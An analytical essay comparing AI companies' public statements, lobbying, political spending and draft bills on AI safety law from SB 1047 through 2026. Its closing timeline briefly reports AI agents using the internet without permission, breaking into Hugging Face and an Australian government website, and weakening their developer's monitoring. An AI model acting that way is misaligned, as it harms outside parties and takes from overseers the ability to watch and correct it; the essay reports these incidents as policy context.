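Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His claim is nearly right, although OpenAI's letter does object to the attorney general and a new state board overseeing safety plans. It doesn't argue against testing, audits or incident reports. The Future of Life Institute's summary of OpenAI's position is misleading because it lists outside evaluations and incident reporting among the requirements that OpenAI said would hinder innovation, and the letter mentions neither.

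### Which objections explain the opposition

The argument for federal regulation has some merit, since a state agency can't easily check whether a model helps people build weapons when much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But SB 1047 left most of the checking to developers and their auditors. It also required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it. The predicted patchwork of state laws did not yet exist, because no other state had a comparable law.

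OpenAI's federal alternatives also weaken the argument. In its letter, OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress. By its description, one would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would improve AI education. It named no federal bill that would have required a safety plan or a test. The argument explains why OpenAI didn't want California to enforce these duties, but not why it offered no federal version of them.

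The bill differed most from a voluntary promise on liability. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers, so a weak or neglected plan could have counted against the company. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that liability is "alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. Gandhi was not a neutral source, and OpenAI's letter doesn't mention liability.

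Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be held responsible for whatever others did with them. Wiener answered that the bill didn't ban open-sourcing. In the final version, the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies wouldn't cause critical harm, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on substantial retraining. This was a real burden for Meta, which can't recall weights it has published. That burden doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, since they kept their most powerful models closed.

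No single objection explains all three companies' positions. Concern about open models largely explains Meta's, and a preference for federal regulation explains part of OpenAI's and Google's. All three had promised in Seoul to judge their own safety, and all three resisted a bill that would have let a state judge it instead. This may have mattered more to them than the reasons they gave, though that is only an inference. It fits OpenAI's letter, which supported the bill's purpose but proposed no amendment that would have made the bill acceptable.

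Enforcing SB 1047's whistleblower provisions might have changed how companies behaved internally. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Markup about a breach of internal safety rules in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Kokotajlo believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these provisions in their long letters. OpenAI replied that its policy already protects employees who raise concerns, including with government agencies, and if so, the provisions should have required little change from the company.

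### Anthropic's qualified support

Anthropic compared the bill with its own practice more directly than the others did. In a "support if amended" letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) called the bill's safety plans "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted. It had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a $100 million model. This is useful evidence against the claim that such plans would cripple the industry, because Anthropic had tried one and was still asking for changes to the bill.

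Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science was too young for a state to know which precautions worked, and that its own policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities when first applied to a product. It proposed requiring every large developer to publish a safety plan but letting the company decide the contents. The state could step in before any harm if a company failed to carry out its plan, lied about it or created an imminent danger. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

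Anthropic's version was stricter than a voluntary promise because it would have made companies answerable for rules they had written themselves, but it would also have let them write weak rules. Anthropic was relying on the fear of liability after a disaster to discourage this, and that fear may not do much to restrain a company that thinks a disaster is unlikely.

Other requests would have reduced the duties. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with it. It also wanted narrower whistleblower protections that left out contractors, and no requirement for cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. The final bill kept the 72-hour deadline, the protections for contractors and the identity checks. But, as Anthropic had asked, legislators dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and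 the rules on uniform pricing, narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, and made the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to its liability.

On August 21, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". It still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It agreed in theory that the federal government might be the best place for such rules, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

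In this letter, Anthropic did not endorse the bill or ask Newsom to sign it, though supporters sometimes describe the letter as an endorsement. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, writes that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". Still, Anthropic publicly answered the main criticisms of the bill and gave reasons for passing it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were resisting it.

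### Musk's support and xAI's practice

Elon Musk supported the bill more plainly. On August 26, 2024, he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, citing AI's "risk to the public" (Fortune, 2024). The bill would also have applied to his own company, xAI, if it trained a large enough model.

But xAI was slow to write the kind of safety plan that the bill would have required. It missed the Seoul deadline and, according to Çelebi (2025) in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, also missed its own deadline of May 10, 2025. It did not finish its framework until that August, almost a year after Musk's post. Weeks later, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had already broken its policy.

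A company that lags on safety can sincerely want a law, perhaps because it expects to improve only when everyone has to. If that was Musk's reasoning, xAI should have kept supporting such laws, but the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from xAI on the later California and New York bills. In May 2026, President Trump postponed a federal order on AI safety after reported lobbying by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Tech Jack Solutions, citing a report in The Guardian. This evidence is second-hand, and the order may have had flaws. The only evidence of xAI's support for such laws is one post by its chief executive, published two days before the Assembly's final vote.

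### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter to Newsom

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 Wiener turned their recommendations into a second bill, SB 53.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a powerful new model, a summary of its risks and the steps they took to follow their framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It protects whistleblowers and lets the state penalise companies that break their own published commitments. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a legislative analysis for the state Assembly, calls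 it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". SB 53 does not require a yearly audit, and it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

The resulting bill is close to what Anthropic requested in 2024, including the 15-day period, but it lacks the liability for catastrophes that was central to Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would formalise what the company and many others already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar frameworks. The company feared that without a law, competition would push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also asked for more than the bill required, including more detail about companies' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

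Meta took no position while the bill was before the legislature, but after it passed, the company called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement. That is fairly consistent with its objections to SB 1047. A disclosure law doesn't make Meta responsible for what other people do with its open models, so its objections to SB 1047 probably reflected more than a dislike of regulation. Google left the public argument to a trade group that opposed the bill.

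OpenAI's position on SB 53 is disputed. The Future of Life Institute lists the company as having no public stance, while some critics count it among the bill's opponents. Both readings are based on a letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom on August 11, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's code, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or ask Newsom to sign or veto it.

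OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code. It had also committed to working on national security evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Under Lehane's proposal, it would have satisfied California's law almost automatically. A developer could have qualified by signing the EU code without following it. It could instead have relied on a federal testing agreement, which need not require it to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers.

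Lehane's best argument was that the requirements California was considering would duplicate similar ones already in the EU code. Complying with several versions of one rule costs money without making anyone safer. Lehane also argued that a state can't carry out reviews that need classified information, but SB 53 called for disclosures from companies and didn't require California to test their models. In the letter, Lehane urged the state to spare small developers, which the bill already did.

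The institute is correct that OpenAI took no formal stance on SB 53, but OpenAI asked for an exemption that would have left the bill with little power over the company. In effect, OpenAI opposed being bound by the bill, even if it did not object to the bill's contents. This was also a change from 2023, when OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European law whose code it now wanted California to accept. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter.

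### New York and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would require large developers to have a safety plan and to report incidents within 72 hours. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, notes that the act applies only to developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered cloud companies and auditors, and that it lacks the whistleblower protections found in most similar rules. The leading labs already had safety plans by then, but few took a public position of their own on the bill. Trade groups representing Google and Meta fought it, and Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

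Companies that prefer federal rules can disagree about what should happen until those rules exist. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured some form of preemption (federal law overriding state law) that year, arguing that conflicting state laws would slow innovation. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards.

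The Future of Life Institute later suggested that Anthropic had departed from this position, because Anthropic said, when endorsing SB 53, that the federal government was best placed to handle frontier safety. But Anthropic had taken much the same view in its August 2024 letter. It has been fairly consistent in preferring a federal law while still wanting state laws in the meantime.

A federal law that required frameworks, tests and incident reports could preempt state laws without reducing safety, and it would cover developers in all fifty states. Google asked for preemption together with a light federal framework. But if Congress blocks state laws before passing its own, nothing compels a company to continue its voluntary safety practices. A lab that supports preemption on those terms is asking to remain free to drop those practices, even if it follows them now.

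### Illinois and OpenAI's change of position

By July 2026, OpenAI was praising state laws. Illinois had followed California and New York with SB 315, which adds independent verification of companies' key disclosures. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this approach "reverse federalism". The theory is that states can create a national standard before Congress does by passing laws that mirror one another.

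Lehane listed three elements that every state should adopt: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. SB 1047 had contained versions of all three, but OpenAI had opposed it, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI now supported state regulation. Lehane kept part of that argument, warning that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews.

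OpenAI may have changed its mind after Congress went two years without passing such a law. The new laws are also less demanding than SB 1047 because they focus on disclosure. And once California and New York had acted, OpenAI had good reason to want other states to copy them, since following one rule in three states is cheaper than following three different rules. OpenAI's praise for California's law is weak evidence that it sincerely supports the law, because the praise came after the debate over it had ended. Its support for audits is stronger evidence, since California's law doesn't require them and OpenAI's own framework leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion.

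OpenAI argued for the existing state laws but against stricter ones. Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and urged them to keep to the core elements. His list for a federal law includes whistleblower protections and strong security standards, which are not in the list for states. OpenAI called a federal proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step, and asked Congress for more in August and September.

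The table lists positions that companies or their leaders took and excludes those of trade groups. A dash means that evidence is missing, not that the company was neutral.

| Law | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | — | Lobbied to narrow it, 2022–23 | Lobbied to narrow it, 2022–23 | Lobbied to weaken it, 2023 | — |
| SB 1047, California | Support if amended, July 2024; benefits "likely" exceed costs, August 2024 | Opposed unless amended, 2024 | Objected, June 2024 | Opposed, August 2024 | Musk supported it, August 2024 |
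| Federal preemption | Opposed the moratorium, 2025 | Supported, 2025 | Supported, 2025 | Supported, 2025; backed matching state laws until a federal one exists, July 2026 | — |
| EU code of practice | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Refused, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Signed the safety chapter only, 2025 |
| SB 53, California | Endorsed, September 2025 | — | Mild praise after it passed, 2025 | Sought an exemption, August 2025; praised the law, July 2026 | — |
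| RAISE Act, New York | Clark criticised it, 2025; welcomed the signed version, December 2025 | — | — | Welcomed the signed version, December 2025 | — |
| SB 315, Illinois | — | — | — | Supported its core elements, July 2026 | — |

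## Do trade groups, political money and private drafts say the same as the companies?

Companies also influence laws through others and in private. A company can pay dues to a trade group that fights a bill, its executives can fund advertisements against the bill's author, and its lobbyists can hand legislators a draft that the public never sees. A company could use any of these to defeat or weaken a rule it praises in its own name.

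A company is fully responsible for a draft its staff wrote and for a donation from its account. It shares responsibility for a trade group's lobbying, because it helps fund the group and can object in public. An executive's personal donation is harder to judge. Employees are entitled to their own politics, but when a company's president spends millions to influence the regulation of its main product, outsiders can reasonably ask whether the company agrees.

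### Trade groups

A trade group's position is usually a compromise among many members, so any one of them may have argued for something else. But a member that stays silent still benefits if the group wins, and never has to defend the group's arguments. Trade groups opposed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act while members such as Google said little themselves, so those members may look more neutral on the two bills than they were. This problem doesn't arise with SB 1047, which Google and Meta criticised under their own names.

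Trade groups sometimes ask for the same thing as their members. Google and Meta, which both supported federal preemption in 2025, belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's head, Matt Schruers, called for one national standard that companies could follow in all fifty states.

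Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules would be especially costly for small businesses. That may be true of the laws he mentioned, such as age-verification requirements that clash with limits on collecting personal data, but it is a weak argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply only to large developers.

Schruers said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". But a harmonised approach could be strict or lenient. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would also be harmonised. A trade group can call for a harmonised approach without saying how strict the rules should be, which is what its members are most likely to disagree about.

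### Leading the Future and OpenAI

Most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterm elections went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts in federal races. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. The network says it raised $125 million that year, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which draws on The Intercept's analysis of election filings. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

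The network supports candidates of any party who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Build American AI has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*.

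Few voters would have learned this from the advertisements. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of talking about jobs or immigration and sometimes not mentioning AI. The rival network linked to Anthropic did much the same. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes an AI-funded advertisement that praises an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Such an advertisement doesn't reveal its funders' position on AI governance, so their choice of candidates is better evidence.

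Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Think Big spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Bores lost the primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs". Other legislators had reason to notice the loss, though it doesn't prove that the money decided the race.

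In February 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company itself wasn't contributing to super PACs or to the nonprofits that often work alongside them, and that employees could support whom they liked. He told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). The AI companies have stressed that they are independent of the political groups.

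The separation may be incomplete. Andreessen Horowitz owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's global policy chief was involved in conceiving Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times. If that report is right, the company's policy operation was close to the group from the start, even though the company gave it no money. That still wouldn't show that OpenAI chose Bores as a target.

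OpenAI and the network both wanted a national framework, but they differed on state laws. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when the governor signed it in December 2025, and in the following months a group that OpenAI's president helped to fund spent millions against the act's sponsor. By July 2026 OpenAI was encouraging states to pass laws that mirrored one another, whereas Build American AI had opposed all state regulation. OpenAI can fairly say that Brockman's money isn't its own, but the explanation that it wanted control over its own political spending doesn't show whether it agreed with how Brockman's money was spent.

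In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. That month, OpenAI's leaders were calling for slower development and asking Congress for binding rules. Brockman may have changed his mind or decided that the money wasn't working.

### Meta's refund and Anthropic's donations

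Meta put its own money into politics, so it can't attribute the spending to an individual. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, both aimed at state contests. In the autumn it withdrew $25 million of this $65 million. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer broke the news, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes as evidence that opponents of regulation were losing ground. That is plausible, but Meta could have asked for the refund for other reasons.

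Meta's spending on state races is also at odds with how little it said about state bills. It took no position on SB 53 until the bill had passed, yet it set aside $65 million to influence the election of state legislators, who write the laws that Meta wants Congress to override. A company that sets aside that much for state elections is not neutral about state legislation, even if it never writes to legislators about their bills.

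Anthropic also gave company money, but to the other side. In February 2026 it pledged $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, saying it didn't "want to sit on the sideline". Scripps News reported that the group had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, or roughly double the company's original pledge. The group has also received millions from undisclosed donors, the same lack of transparency that critics object to in Build American AI.

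Public First passed $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, according to a TechCrunch count summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The donation fits Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, but fits less well with the federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists were showing to Congress that autumn, which would have overridden much of SB 53.

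Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries by TechCrunch's count, including the $8 million against Bores. That is about 22% of what it said it raised in 2025. The Intercept found that the two biggest AI networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general elections. Most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in competitive November races lost, though dozens in safer seats won. A donor who backs likely winners may be buying access more than changing who gets elected, so the list of winners is weaker evidence of the network's aims than the campaign against Bores.

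### What lobbying reports leave out

Federal lobbying reports reveal less about a company's position than election filings, which show which candidates the money helped or hurt. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company must report each quarter roughly how much it spent, which issues and bills it lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies it contacted. It doesn't have to report what it asked for, so two companies that each spend $1 million on the same bill, one to pass it and one to kill it, could file identical reports.

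Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The increase shows that the company was trying harder to influence Congress, but not whether it wanted a strict law or a weak one. The magazine also found that Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 over the past year promoting data-centre construction in California. A company can want both strict rules for dangerous models and easier permits for data centres, and a single lobbying total would combine its spending on both.

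Private positions usually come out through leaks and interviews, and these don't always reveal a contradiction with public ones. In May 2025, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would preempt state AI laws. The following month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation "too blunt" (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Anthropic had privately lobbied for the same position he then defended in public, and annoyed the White House by doing so.

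OpenAI's private letters on a Massachusetts safety bill were also consistent with its public position, set out by Lehane, that states should pass matching laws. Its policy executives objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested that the state consider something similar to the Illinois bill (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill.

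In July 2026, Punchbowl reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to a summary in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose the risks of their systems publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The account is second-hand and brief, but it suggests that Anthropic was firmer in supporting disclosure than in supporting the government's power to stop a model, a preference that also appeared in its own draft.

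### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) set out its public position in June in the Advanced AI Framework. The proposed rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, and hire an independent evaluator who could publicly disagree with them.

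Anthropic also wrote that there should "be a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It was unsure how best to do this and offered several options. News outlets reported this position, including The Next Web in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The leaked text lets readers compare Anthropic's published position with what it was asking for in private. The table relies partly on Hashim's (2026) reading of the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

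| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Catastrophic risk, defined as in SB 53 | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| When the government may act | A developer or evaluator finds a "significant risk" of such harm, or the required reports or evaluations are missing or inadequate | The risk is foreseeable and imminent |
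| Who can stop a model | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evaluators | Government standards; licensing, ratings and random assignment as possibilities | Registration with Commerce; evaluators certify themselves |
| Use inside the company | Companies report on riskier internal models | A court can halt internal use |
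| State laws | No preemption unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Preempts state laws on frontier AI and bars states from suspending models |

### The billion-dollar threshold

The threshold attracted the most attention, but it is the part of the draft that best matches what Anthropic had already published. In June, Anthropic had recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the draft uses the same numbers. Mother Jones objected that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That overstates the problem, because the threshold limits when the government can stop a model, while the duties to test models, publish results and hire evaluators would apply regardless.

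But SB 53's threshold has a different effect in Anthropic's draft. California uses the definition mainly to decide which risks companies must assess and disclose, so a high threshold does limited harm there. In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold helps determine whether a judge may intervene at all.

The word "imminent" may matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of enabling a $40 billion cyberattack within a year. The expected damage is $2 billion (0.05 × $40 billion), twice the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 5% chance over a year isn't imminent. An attack that was almost certain to happen tomorrow but would cause only $500 million in damage would fall below the threshold.

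Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that no incident the leading labs have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the draft's test is the risk of future harm, so past incidents aren't quite the right measure. The takeover of the internet that Amodei feared within a year would presumably cost far more than $1 billion, though it is much less clear that Commerce could have convinced a judge that this was about to happen.

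Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics a few days after the leak that the threshold came from California law and left companies' liability intact, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The draft required companies to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, so Mowshowitz was wrong to suggest that an incident like the Hugging Face one would trigger nothing under it.

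### How hard it would be to stop a model

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to suspend a model and explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the court would not also be told to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

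Requiring a judge was consistent with the framework, since Anthropic had listed court enforcement among its options in June, but the draft changed what Commerce had to prove. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk could by itself be grounds for action, whereas the draft, as Hashim reads it, would require Commerce to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said. Cimino described the aim as letting Commerce go to court with the support of an evaluator's assessment, which is closer to the framework than to Hashim's account of the draft.

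Cimino said that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but that officials could abuse the power to halt a model, so it needs a meaningful standard. Mowshowitz answered that existing workplace-safety law already lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the other side. He wants the same for AI, with the model taken down first and the argument held afterwards, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. The government might also know little about a lab beyond what an evaluator chosen by that lab had reported.

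Anthropic's draft is harder to defend on how evaluators are chosen. In June the company had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the least demanding evaluators, and had suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it. The draft had no licensing for evaluators, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer labs the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Cimino said Anthropic was still thinking through how to prevent this. The company had already published several ideas, but none of them was in the draft its lobbyists were circulating.

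### Preemption

The draft departs furthest from the framework on state law. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Those measures included letting an agency fine developers for releasing dangerous models or ban further releases until they fixed the problem. The draft's power to block models was weaker, yet the draft overrode parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Bores, who had an interest as the sponsor of one of those laws, correctly argued that by Anthropic's own standard the bill should not have preempted state laws at all.

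The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's bill, a state court might have been unable to grant such a request even if it agreed with it. This is why Calvin argued that the bill could leave the public less protected than existing law does, even though it created a new federal power to stop models.

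Cimino defended preemption in principle, comparing it to federal control of nuclear safety. The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and state liability law to the states. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that doesn't limit state regulation, so a bill without preemption might fail. But Cimino also said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promise to revise.

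A discussion draft is partly an opening bid, and a company may offer legislators less than it would ideally like. But Anthropic had presented a strong federal law as a condition for preemption, not as something to trade away. Readers of the framework would have thought that Anthropic opposed the kind of deal its staff were proposing.

### Was the draft a retreat?

Critics mainly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). That bill also preempts state laws, but it sets standards for evaluators and gives officials wide powers to write further rules. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department almost no rulemaking power and blocked much state action, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules as AI changed. A year earlier, when endorsing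 SB 53, Anthropic had asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

The draft was stronger in other respects. Hashim thought it undermined Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first, but praised its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Bullock noted that auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information. Even Mowshowitz acknowledged that the power to halt a model's internal use was an improvement, because a dangerous model can escape from a lab without ever being released.

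Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government using its powers against the company than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", saw a more respectable version of the same motive, since someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could use against a particular company.

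Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. These actions are a good argument for judicial review and equal treatment of developers, both of which were in the framework, but not for letting evaluators certify themselves or taking away state courts' power to stop a dangerous model.

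Anthropic's public position changed again on November 30, when Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include government-approved testing and outside audits that could block an unsafe model, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as opposition to broad preemption.

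On preemption, Amodei's essay is closer to the June framework than to the October draft, and arguably goes further than either. Some of the change may be a response to the backlash, and some may reflect the summer's incidents, which Cimino said Anthropic was still working into its proposals. If Anthropic's lobbyists now offer Congress a bill that lets states exceed the federal minimum, the company's private and public positions will match again. If they keep offering the October language, the essay won't be a reliable indication of what the company wants.

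## Did OpenAI's call for binding rules in 2026 match its own practice?

In May 2026, OpenAI wanted states to copy one another's AI disclosure laws. By September, it wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. In between, its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little human involvement) broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was asking for rules on reporting, testing and monitoring in the same months that its own reporting and monitoring were failing.

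### Two timelines

| 2026 | What OpenAI asked for | What OpenAI did or learned |
|---|---|---|
| May | Matching state laws, including audits in Illinois | One of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| July | No additions to the core state rules (July 15) | Its agents broke into Hugging Face; it noticed on July 19 and said so publicly on July 21 |
| August | An extension of California's SB 53 to models in training and evaluation (August 21) | It published a full account and new safeguards (August 26) |
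| September | Mandatory national rules and four more California bills (September 9) | It told Australia about a breach of a government website (September 10) and published six other cases of misbehaviour (September 16) |
| October | — | It disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring (October 20) |

In May, OpenAI was mostly trying to shape rules it expected anyway. Chris Lehane said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that California and New York were always going to regulate, and that the question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. He modelled OpenAI's plan on the tech industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely saw as giveaways to the industry. Politico judged that the AI laws OpenAI favoured were more permissive than those safety advocates wanted, with little new liability for catastrophes.

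Illinois was the exception, because OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits there. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had clashed with the company over California's bills, had expected it to ask Illinois to drop the audits and called the endorsement a pleasant surprise.

On July 15 Lehane was still warning states against "policy creep". Five weeks later OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53, the state's AI law. In a LinkedIn post, it proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

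On September 9 Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI now wanted national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but only for the few labs with the most capable models. It also endorsed four California bills, which covered organisations that assess AI risks, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI said it had not backed some of these bills before and had reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities. Lehane still wanted states to converge, but wrote that this "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

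Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI had supported, but OpenAI supported it only after Governor Newsom signed it. Calvin had already called a similar line in the August post "a little funny".

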